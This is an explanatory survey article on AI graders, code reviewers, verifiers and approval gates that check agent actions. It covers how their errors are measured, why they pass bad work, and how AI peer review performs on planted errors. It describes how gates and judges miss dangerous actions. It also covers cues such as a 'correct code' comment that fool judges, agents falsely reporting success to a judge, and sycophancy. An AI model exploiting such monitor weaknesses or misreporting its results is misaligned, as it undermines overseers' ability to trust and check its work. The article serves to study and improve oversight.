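# AI models whose job is to reject: how reviewers, graders and approval gates fail, and how they are trained and calibrated

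## What these models decide and how their mistakes are counted

A grader is an AI model that scores work or decides whether it passes. Most graders are large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and much of what they grade comes from other LLMs. Research papers often call such a model a "judge" and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Organisations use graders mainly because models now produce code, answers and actions faster than people can check them. Some of that work is bad, so a grader has to reject some of it, and it can fail by rejecting too little or too much.

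Code review is one of the most common jobs for these models. A reviewer is a grader that also names specific faults. OpenAI's code reviewer reads a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program, and comments where it finds a bug. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that it comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Pull request authors change the code after 46% of those comments. Neither figure is an error rate, since an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

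An answer grader has a simpler task. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two LLMs judged whether other models' answers were correct on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. Each answering model's score is the share of its answers judged correct.

A verifier is a grader that checks correctness, and developers often use its verdicts as rewards when they train another model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) describes Doctor-R1, a clinical agent that receives a reward from an LLM judge at every turn, based partly on safety. When a verifier wrongly passes an output used in training, the training reinforces that output.

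An approval gate decides whether an action runs or a change goes through. OpenAI's Auto-review checks the actions that Codex requests outside its sandbox, the restricted area of a computer where the agent may work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the gate, which denied 7.

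That is a rejection rate of about 1%. Selective conferences reject most of their submissions. AAAI (2026), an association of AI researchers, reviewed roughly 23,000 papers for the main track of its January 2026 conference and accepted fewer than one in five. The rate can differ widely even within one product. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that coding agent reject 3% of its requests for permission to act but 39% of the plans it presents. None of these rates is necessarily the right one. The right rate depends on how much of the incoming work is bad and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a 1% rejection rate alone doesn't show that a grader is lenient.

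### The four outcomes of a verdict

Suppose that every item is either good or bad, and that the grader either passes or rejects it. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Grader passes it | Grader rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Good item | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Bad item | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The false rejection rate is the share of good items that the grader rejects. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad items that it passes. The catch rate is the share of bad items that it rejects, so the catch rate and the false acceptance rate add up to 100%. The base rate, which many papers call prevalence, is the share of submitted items that are bad. It does not depend on the grader.

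All of this depends on having a trustworthy label for each item. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats human judgement as the truth and assumes that the humans agree or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure. This is reasonable for checking arithmetic but much less so for judging the merit of a research paper.

Published error rates need careful reading because authors disagree on which verdict counts as "positive", and a false positive under one convention is a false negative under the other. Lee and colleagues and Fiedler count correct work as positive. So do Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, who had 14 LLMs check feedback on students' programs, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, who studied LLMs checking solutions to reasoning problems. Ghafouri counts a warning as positive,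 as do Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of LLMs that audit recommendations.

| Plain term | Where "positive" means good work | Where "positive" means bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | True negative rate, specificity | True positive rate, sensitivity, recall, hit rate |
| False acceptance rate | False positive rate | False negative rate, miss rate |
| False rejection rate | False negative rate | False positive rate, false alarm rate |

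A reader who confuses the two conventions can get the meaning backwards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false negative rate of 17% for the company's approval gate on a set of real overeager actions. "Positive" there means dangerous, so the gate let 17% of those actions through. Under the convention of Jain and colleagues, the same words would mean that the gate had blocked 17% of harmless actions, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. The quickest way to tell the conventions apart is to check whether the percentage is a share of the good items or of the bad ones.

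Some measures cannot be converted from one labeling to the other. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that swapping the labels merely swaps sensitivity and specificity, but turns precision into a different quantity. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are right, so it measures the share of rejections that were deserved when "positive" means bad, and the share of passes that were deserved when it means good.

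### One grader, two piles of work

The table shows the results for a grader that passes 96% of good items and rejects 25% of bad ones, rates rounded from the leniency that Jain and colleagues measured. It covers two sets of 1,000 items. In the first, 7.5% of the items are bad, which is about the share that were invalid in their human-labelled data. In the second, 75% are bad.

| | 75 bad items in 1,000 | 750 bad items in 1,000 |
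|---|---|---|
| Good items passed | 888 | 240 |
| Good items rejected | 37 | 10 |
| Bad items passed | 56 | 562 |
| Bad items rejected | 19 | 188 |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 43% |
| Bad share of what it passes | 6% | 70% |
| Good share of what it rejects | 66% | 5% |

The grader is the same in both columns. Almost all of the 91% comes from the 925 good items, which a grader that tends to approve gets right by default. A grader that passed everything would score 92.5% on the same pile and catch no bad items. On the second pile, where the grader scores 43%, one that rejected everything would score 75%. Accuracy is an average over whatever mix of work arrives, so a grader can score higher by leaning toward the verdict that is correct more often.

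In the bottom row, two out of three rejections on the mostly good pile are mistakes, even though the grader rejects only 4% of good work. The same happens with much better graders when faults are rare. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of a clinical agent's runs contained a fault, only 25% of the warnings from the strongest of six judges would point to a real fault. If 5% of runs contained one, the figure would be 63%.

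The pass rate also misleads, because it understates changes in the quality of the work. It equals the good share of the work times the rate at which the grader passes good items, plus the base rate times the false acceptance rate. In the example, it falls from 94% to 80% while the share of good work falls from 92.5% to 25%. Collot and colleagues show that a grader shrinks every real difference by a constant factor, the catch rate minus the false rejection rate, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. Here *J* is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, so a real fall of 67.5 percentage points appears as one of about 14.

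*J* does not depend on the base rate, and Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing between judges, usually in the form of balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which a judge gets good and bad items right. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 items violated a policy. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable items; Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, and their argument holds for their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. In a gate, however, choosing A over B means 16 more violations caught and 64 more acceptable items rejected, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed violation does.

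The example also assumes that the two rates stay fixed when the base rate changes, which is often false. Jain and colleagues, whose correction method relies on this assumption, call it strong. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's solutions and found that the catch rate depends heavily on which model made the mistake. On mathematics problems, one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the weak model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which is easy to spot. A strong model's early error is harder to spot because the rest of the argument is consistent with it. Verifiers also passed fewer correct solutions when the problems were hard, but the catch rate showed no steady trend with difficulty.

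Fiedler found a similar dependence with answers to biology questions. The judge Gemma 4 31B had a *J* of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. On mathematics questions the two values were close, 0.64 and 0.67, so a judge that is consistent across models in one subject may not be in another.

The 43% is not a forecast, because it assumes that the grader still catches 25% of the bad items and rejects 4% of the good ones in the second pile. If that pile is worse because weaker authors wrote it, the grader may well catch more than 25% of the bad items. If it is worse because the tasks are harder, the grader may reject more than 4% of the good ones. We would need labelled items from the second pile to tell which is happening.

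### Discrimination and threshold

One grader may be unable to tell good work from bad, while another that makes just as many mistakes may tell them apart well but reject work only when the evidence against it is overwhelming. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, distinguishes these two causes of error.

Suppose a grader scores each item by how bad it seems and rejects those that score above a threshold. Good items tend to score lower than bad ones, but the two distributions overlap because some good work looks suspicious and some bad work looks fine. Lowering the threshold makes the grader reject more bad items but also more good ones, and raising it does the reverse. As long as the distributions stay the same, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Both can fall together only if the grader discriminates better, meaning that the distributions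 move further apart or become narrower.

For humps in the shape of normal curves with equal spread, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. With rejection as the positive verdict, they read:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false rejection rate)]

*z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. *d′* is the distance between the humps, in units of their spread. *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the humps, and it is positive for a grader that is reluctant to reject and negative for one that rejects readily. The grader in the example has a *d′* of about 1.1 and a *c* of about +1.2, so it is weak and lenient. The next table shows the effect of moving its threshold without changing its *d′*, and then of raising *d′* to 2.5.

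| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy, 75 bad in 1,000 | Accuracy, 750 bad in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 25% | 4% | 91% | 43% |
| Same *d′*, neutral threshold | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Same *d′*, strict threshold | 90% | 58% | 45% | 78% |
| *d′* of 2.5, original false rejection rate | 77% | 4% | 95% | 82% |

The top three rows describe the same level of skill, but accuracy doesn't show this. It is highest at the lenient setting for one pile and at the strict setting for the other. Real humps may not have equal spread, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) sets out a version of the theory for unequal ones. The exact numbers would change, but there would still be a trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false rejections. If a grader also reports its confidence, each confidence level can serve as a threshold. Plotting the catch rate against the false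 rejection rate at every level gives the ROC curve, which shows all the trade-offs available to that grader.

Chen and colleagues observed a shift in the rejection threshold of five LLMs that audited restaurant recommendations. Half the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, and the evidence of the fault was always in view. The experimenters varied how elaborate an account of the recommending assistant's checks came with each recommendation, and whether each piece of evidence named the restaurant it described. Where the evidence did not name the restaurant, going from no account to the most elaborate one cut pooled accuracy from 80% to 70%. The catch rate stayed at 99% or above, while false rejections rose from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity (*d′*) went from 2.42 to 2.68, and the threshold (*c*) from −0.94 to −1.58. Accuracy fell because the auditors rejected more readily, not because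 they became worse at telling faulty recommendations from sound ones. With so few missed faults the *d′* values are rough, but the rise in false rejections does not depend on them.

A grader's discrimination can change just as sharply, and it depends on the information the grader is given as well as on the model. Ghafouri planted single errors in correct runs of a clinical agent. Given only the task and the final answer, six judges flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones, which is no better than chance. Given the full record, including the data the hospital system returned, the same judges flagged 84% of the faulty runs and 6% of the correct ones. Misses and false alarms both fell, which shifting the threshold could not have achieved.

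In practice, discrimination and the threshold often change together. Anthropic's gate begins with a fast filter, instructed to lean toward blocking, that wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower step then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. With both steps, the gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of dangerous ones. By the formulas above, *d′* rose from about 2.9 to 3.6 while the threshold moved well toward acceptance. The dangerous set held only 52 actions, so the gain in discrimination is uncertain.

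Developers can shift a model's threshold by rewording its instructions. OpenAI's code reviewer reports more findings when its instructions ask for as many bugs as possible than when they ask for only the most certain and critical ones. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the verifier used in training and the reviewer that engineers see should be set differently. During training, they want to catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate an over-sensitive verifier. In daily use, they accept some missed bugs because engineers stop reading reviews that contain too many false alarms.

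## Why graders approve work that should fail

Language models that grade other models' work tend to pass bad work more readily than they reject good work. In an early report of this, *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues had LLMs mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions against the accepted answers. To measure leniency, they assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guesses, and they estimated how often it answers "correct" when guessing. An even-handed judge would do so half the time. The estimate was 69% for GPT-4 Turbo, 90% for Llama 3 70B and 99% for Llama 2 70B.

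By that model, GPT-4 Turbo passed about 9% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of right ones. It did worst on answers that gave only part of what the question asked for, catching 34% of them, compared with 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing.

### Fourteen judges and 366 faulty programs

Jain and colleagues measured the bias on a task with no answer key. They took 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen LLMs each corrected the programs and commented on the lines that needed changing. The same 14 models then listed the student's mistakes, compared them with the proposed fix, and judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled all the comments from six of the models. Of these 5,973 comments, 453 were invalid, because they made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that did not exist.

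Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also passed the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. Its *d′*, a measure of how well it tells valid comments from invalid ones, is about 1.1, the same as for a judge with the typical rates. Gemini therefore seems to have caught more invalid comments because it rejected comments more readily.

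Only about 7.5% of the comments are invalid, so a judge can miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro catches the most faults but is right about 82% of the time, against 91% for a judge with the typical rates, so a developer who chose by accuracy would discard it. The scores that lenient judges give also look plausible. Claude Opus 3's comments were 95.4% valid, and a judge with the typical rates would report 95.0%. The same judge would report 93% for GPT-4, whose comments were 86.5% valid, so the error is large only for the model with the most invalid comments.

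A high leaderboard rank did not predict a good catch rate either. Jain and colleagues compared the catch rates with the models' Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and found that some highly rated models caught few invalid comments. The votes reward writing answers that people prefer, which is a different skill from finding faults in someone else's answer. Elo ratings are also relative, so they don't show how often a model is right. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) showed that they can also make judgements look more orderly than they are. On a leaderboard where LLMs do the judging, the judges' scores on five criteria left about 55% of the variation in their overall verdicts unexplained, but none was left unexplained after conversion to Elo ratings.

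### Voting, vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues tried several ways of combining the judges to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid, and measured how far the estimates were from the human figures.

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 |
| Veto by 4 of 14 judges, repaired data | 2.8 |
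| Regression, five models' comments labelled | 1.2 |

The majority vote passed a comment if at least 8 of the 14 judges called it valid. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, often because a judge had misquoted the comment or invented a label such as "partially valid". A missing verdict had the same effect as a vote to reject. Matching up the garbled output cut the missing share to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points, so most of the gain from voting came from cleaning the data. The majority still caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

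The veto rejected a comment if at least four judges called it invalid. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and passed 95.5% of the valid ones. Its error was still only 2.8 points because its two kinds of mistake largely cancel out. With 7.5% of comments invalid, it wrongly passes about 5.2% of all comments and wrongly rejects about 4.2%, so the estimated share of valid comments is only a point too high. This is good enough for comparing models, but a reviewer that used the veto to filter comments would let most of the invalid ones through. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

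Voting can't catch a fault that every judge misses, and more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. Newer judges also share mistakes. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recordings of AI agents using computers and found that a majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by only about a point. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) explains that extra votes add little information because the judges' errors are not independent.

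The regression estimates each judge's two error rates and corrects for them. It starts from the same breakdown of the pass rate as in the previous section, with *g* for the valid share of a model's comments, *a* for the share of valid comments that the judge passes and *r* for its catch rate:

pass rate = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *r*)

The regression estimates 42 unknowns from 196 observed pass rates, one for each pairing of 14 judges with 14 commenting models. The unknowns are a *g* for each model and an *a* and an *r* for each judge. The pass rates alone can't determine these values, because a high rate can result from either good comments or a lenient judge. Jain and colleagues therefore penalised estimates that differed from the human labels, with ten times as much weight on the catch rates as on the pass rates for valid work.

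Without any labels, the regression's error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model's comments, its error matched that of the best vote, and with labels for five models' comments, it fell to 1.2 points. The 1.2 is an average over six trials, each with a different model held out, so it is not strictly comparable with the worst-of-six figures for the votes. The method corrects only the overall score and does not identify which comments are invalid.

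These results all come from one task. Jain and colleagues expect low catch rates on other tasks too, but leave testing that to future work. They also told the judges in the prompt that a teaching assistant had written the comments, which may have encouraged approval.

### Training to please users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. One explanation for lenient grading is that developers train models on ratings that reward agreement, and the models carry the habit into grading. Jain and colleagues use the term "agreeableness bias" for the pattern they found in the two error rates, but they did not test whether a tendency to agree caused it.

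*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) provides causal evidence that training can produce sycophancy. In its experiment, an LLM judge supplied the rewards for training other models, using rubrics that emphasised or suppressed particular prosocial values and never mentioned sycophancy. For 20 values that the experimenters had picked as likely to favour flattery, emphasising them produced more sycophantic models than suppressing them. Randomly chosen values moved sycophancy in both directions. However, the experiment measured replies to users, not verdicts on work.

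Two other experiments come closer to grading. *Check My Work?* (2025) varied the answer that a student suggested when asking a model a question. The models changed their answers on as many as 10 to 20% of questions, usually to the one the student had suggested. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), critiques of arguments scored 14 and 27 for positivity under prompts that discouraged sycophancy, and 50 or more under every other condition. The effect was less consistent for critiques of poems. A less positive critique is not necessarily more accurate, and a prompt can make a model harsher regardless of why it was lenient.

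None of these experiments tested the theory directly, which would mean training one model to please users, leaving a copy without that training, and comparing their catch rates as graders. The theory also has to account for strict judges. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marking GPT-4o's answers to legal questions wrongly rejected 15% of the good answers and wrongly passed only 3% of the bad ones. It tended to fail answers that were true but incomplete, the opposite of what Thakur and colleagues found with trivia.

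### Failing to solve the task

A grader that can't work out the right answer has little to compare a wrong one with. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested this by giving models the official solutions to school and textbook questions and measuring how far their marks differed from human marks, as a share of the marks available. With the solution, GPT-5.2's average error fell from 13.1% to 8.3% and Claude's from 12.0% to 6.5%. The other three models' errors also fell, but none of the five models matched the human markers' 5.1%.

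The experimenters also supplied false solutions, which made every model's marking worse than it was with no solution. Some correct answers received almost no marks because they differed from the false solution. Only the solution changed, so this is good causal evidence that graders err partly because they don't know the answer. But the false solutions made graders too strict, so the experiment doesn't show that ignorance makes them lenient. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a separate finding that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

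Giving a grader the correct answer does not always work. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with different ones and told LLMs to grade against them. The judges often failed to follow the new references, but their accuracy returned almost to normal when the replacement matched the judge's own answer. A judge whose own answer is wrong may therefore pass a response that agrees with it, even with the right answer in the prompt. The physics graders deferred to the solution they were given, perhaps because they had no ready answer of their own to long problems.

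### Plausible presentation

Bad work can also pass because it looks good. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that LLM judges give too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to what the code will do when it runs. It describes code that a judge scored 4 out of 5 and a human scored 2 out of 5, but one example is not enough to establish the claim.

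Sun and colleagues tested judges that saw the last few screenshots of an agent's run along with the agent's account of its reasoning and actions. Removing the text changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw altered only 5 to 7%, about as many as rerunning the same judge. The text clearly affects the verdicts. Sun and colleagues conclude that it also causes the leniency, because an agent that wrongly reports success gives the judge a convincing story. This is plausible but less certain, since removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. The text contained useful evidence as well as misleading claims, so a cleaner test would change only the claim of success.

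Training models to please users may also contribute, by affecting the model that writes the work rather than the one that grades it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) followed two small models through their training and measured how well their written justifications helped a rater tell right answers from wrong ones. After training on human preferences, the justifications became less helpful, mainly for wrong answers, probably because the models had learned to write more fluently whether or not they were right.

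### Irrelevant cues

The clearest causal evidence concerns details that are irrelevant to quality. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect programs in five languages and asked LLMs whether each one worked. They then added comments or made other edits that didn't change the programs' behaviour, so any change in the verdicts came from the edits. The table shows how often the LLMs caught incorrect Python programs.

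| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 64% | 81% | 84% |
| Comment naming an expert author | 61% | 60% | 81% | 84% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 51% | 52% | 65% | 58% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 55% | 52% | 69% | 82% |
| Comment naming a beginner as author | 71% | 68% | 87% | 85% |
| Comment misdescribing the task | 83% | 77% | 86% | 93% |

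The expert's name had little effect. The words "correct code" alone lowered the catch rate by 12 to 25 points, while a comment naming a beginner made the judges somewhat stricter. These cues mostly shift the judges' threshold for approval. With "correct code" at the top, GPT-4o passed 92% of the correct programs, up from 85%, while its *d′* stayed at about 1.4. The misleading task description made it reject far more correct programs, and more incorrect ones too.

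Gemini 2.0 Flash's catch rate also fell, from 64% to 47%, when Moon and colleagues padded the program with eight functions it never used. Asking the model to write test cases before judging reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment from 12 points to 7. But with that prompt, the model passed only 64% of the unaltered correct programs, down from 80%.

Cues can't explain all of the leniency, because the judges also passed between 16% and 37% of the incorrect Python programs with no cue added. The task seems to matter more. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were judges in both studies, caught 63% and 81% of these programs, whereas no judge in Jain and colleagues' study caught more than 53.5% of the invalid comments. Deciding whether a program works may be easier than deciding whether a comment on someone else's program is sound.

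### Judges of 2026

The bias has shrunk in the strongest recent models, and some judges are now biased in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues compared 27 judges on 1,019 agent runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. They also reported results for 284 hard runs, most of which the human labellers had disagreed about.

| Judge | Catch rate, all runs | False rejection rate, all runs | Catch rate, hard runs | False rejection rate, hard runs |
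|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 3% | 17% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 4% | 50% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 19% | 65% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 8% | 68% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 9% | 70% | 30% |

Much of the improvement on the full set comes from a stricter threshold. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.8, discrimination (*d′*) rises only from about 2.3 to 2.6, while the threshold (*c*) falls from +0.7 (clearly lenient) to almost zero. On the hard runs, *d′* also improves, from 0.4 to 1.0, but Opus 4.8 still passes 30% of the failures.

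Sun and colleagues describe leniency as a bias that every family of judges shares, since wrongly accepted runs outnumber wrongly rejected ones by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Some of that gap arises because 57% of the runs were failures, which gave judges more chances to wrongly accept than to wrongly reject. Opus 4.8 is close to balanced, wrongly accepting 11% of failures and wrongly rejecting 9% of successes. Cheaper judges are often much more lenient. The open model Qwen3-VL-30B caught only 46% of all failures and 1.5% of the hard ones. Developers need millions of verdicts for training, so they have a strong incentive to use cheap judges.

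*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models on marking 600 answers to very difficult questions, with the correct answers supplied. The judges were right 96.5% of the time, and 68% of their mistakes were false acceptances. That share also differed widely between models. It was 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which made more false rejections than false acceptances. All the answers came from another Gemini model, so bias towards a related model may explain part of Gemini's result.

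Longer instructions made the judges stricter without making them more accurate. Between the shortest prompt and the longest, false acceptances fell from about 330 to about 250, while false rejections rose from about 76 to about 225. More reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency.

These results may understate the leniency that remains. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, and settled only the other 47 answers by hand. If nearly all the judges passed a wrong answer, it counted as correct. Jain and colleagues' judges made this kind of shared mistake on more than a quarter of the invalid comments. None of the studies in this group has repeated that task with the newer models.

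## Papers and proofs: grading where most submissions should be turned down

A grader that reviews conference papers or checks hard proofs should usually reject them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted 26.6% of its 24,661 submissions in 2026. On *LemmaBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, models correctly proved only 7% to 12.3% of the lemmas. Leniency does little harm to a grader's accuracy when most of the work is good, but it does much more harm in these two fields.

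### Scores for rejected papers

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-mini reviewed 1,441 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. Its scores averaged 6.86 out of 10, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. The gap was widest for weak papers. The model scored about 2.5 points higher than the humans on papers they gave an average of 3.5, and slightly lower on papers they gave an average of 7.5. Papers with extreme scores from one set of reviewers tend to get more moderate scores from any other, which explains some of this pattern but not the overall gap of 1.16 points.

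Of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected, GPT-5-mini gave 479 (96%) a score of 5 or more, which Zhu and colleagues counted as acceptable. That cutoff was lenient, because a 5 on ICLR's scale at the time meant marginally below the acceptance threshold, as Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) explain in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. With a cutoff of 6, the model would have rejected more papers. Telling it to be a tough evaluator cut the share of papers that got an 8 from 50% to 7%, but raised the share below 6 only from 18% to 20%.

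Some models barely separate weak papers from strong ones. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave 165 ICLR 2026 submissions to two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Human reviewers gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. When the models read only the text, they averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group, so moving the acceptance threshold would have helped little. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found a similarly flat pattern in reviews that models wrote without human help.

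Some newer models use the scale much as people do. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three models on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers a median score of 4 and accepted papers a median of 6, the same as the human reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians were 6 and 8. The human reviewers gave higher scores to papers that ICLR chose for talks than to those it accepted only as posters, but none of the three models did.

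In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) asked models for a decision as well as a score. Half of the recent ICLR papers in their test set had been accepted and half rejected. They also trained a small model, PaperScorer, on past decisions. The table treats the conference's decision as correct and adds the measures of discrimination (*d′*) and threshold (*c*) from the first section.

| Grader | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | *d′* | *c* |
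|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading page images | 60% | 13% | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.5, reading text | 36% | 35% | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, with both | 5% | 85% | 0.6 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading page images | 19% | 51% | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| PaperScorer, reading page images | 33% | 31% | 0.9 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.5 ranges from very lenient to extremely strict, while its ability to tell good papers from bad ones changes much less. Konan and colleagues reset some of the thresholds using a small separate sample of papers, so some verdicts in the table are not the model's own. Even so, whether a paper passes can depend more on how the developer sets up the grader than on how well the grader judges papers.

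### How often human reviewers disagree

Conference decisions are unreliable. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23.0% of them, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In a similar experiment in 2014, two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%.

These percentages look modest because both committees rejected most papers. At the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, a 23% disagreement rate means that each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The committees agreed on 77% of decisions, but a grader that rejected every paper would have agreed with either committee about as often. Raw agreement with human decisions is therefore a poor measure of an AI reviewer.

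If we treat the first committee's decisions as correct and score the second committee as a model, it has a false acceptance rate of about 15%, a false rejection rate of about 51% and a *d′* of about 1.0. That is only slightly better than the best graders in the table, although the conferences and years differ. Konan and colleagues loosely estimate that randomness in human decisions would limit even an ideal predictor to about 80% accuracy on a balanced set. PaperScorer reached 68%.

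Much of the disagreement concerns borderline papers. The NeurIPS committees could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and counting those cases as agreement reduces the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. The models that Konan and colleagues tested were also close to chance on papers with middling human scores. A model that disagrees with the conference on a borderline paper may not be wrong, whereas accepting a paper that every reviewer thought poor is much stronger evidence that the model is too lenient.

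### Planted errors

Researchers tested the system behind the largest trial of AI peer review so far by planting errors in papers, so they knew which errors it should find. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which AAAI gave 22,977 papers one AI review each alongside the human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so the trial can't show how many papers the system would have rejected.

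The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs. Respondents rated the AI reviews as better than the human ones at finding technical errors, but more likely to overemphasise minor issues. Of the reviewers and chairs, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. In a separate test with 783 planted errors, a model given a single prompt caught 43%. The full system, which examined each paper in stages and could run code and search the web, caught 64%.

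The choice of model can matter even more. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the errors in astrophysics and 64% in machine learning. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% and 11%. Much longer instructions raised Gemini's catch rates to 37% and 51%, so its results with the short prompt greatly understated what it could find. GPT-5.5 with the long instructions had the best result in machine learning, 81%.

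The best systems performed similarly in other tests. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, report a top catch rate of 72% across eight fields. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. To notice a deletion like this, a reviewer has to know what the paper should contain.

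A reviewer may also find an error and then leave it out of the review. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system mentioned only 27% of 115 planted reasoning errors. It had recorded some of the others in its working log but omitted them from the final review. Biswas and colleagues saw the same with errors about a paper's significance, where the stage devoted to significance caught 53% but the final review mentioned only 45%.

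However, a reviewer's catch rate for errors doesn't measure how well it identifies bad papers, because a good paper can contain a small mistake and a paper with no mistakes can be too unimportant to accept. In the AAAI survey, the most common criticism in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Tests with planted errors mostly don't measure that kind of judgement.

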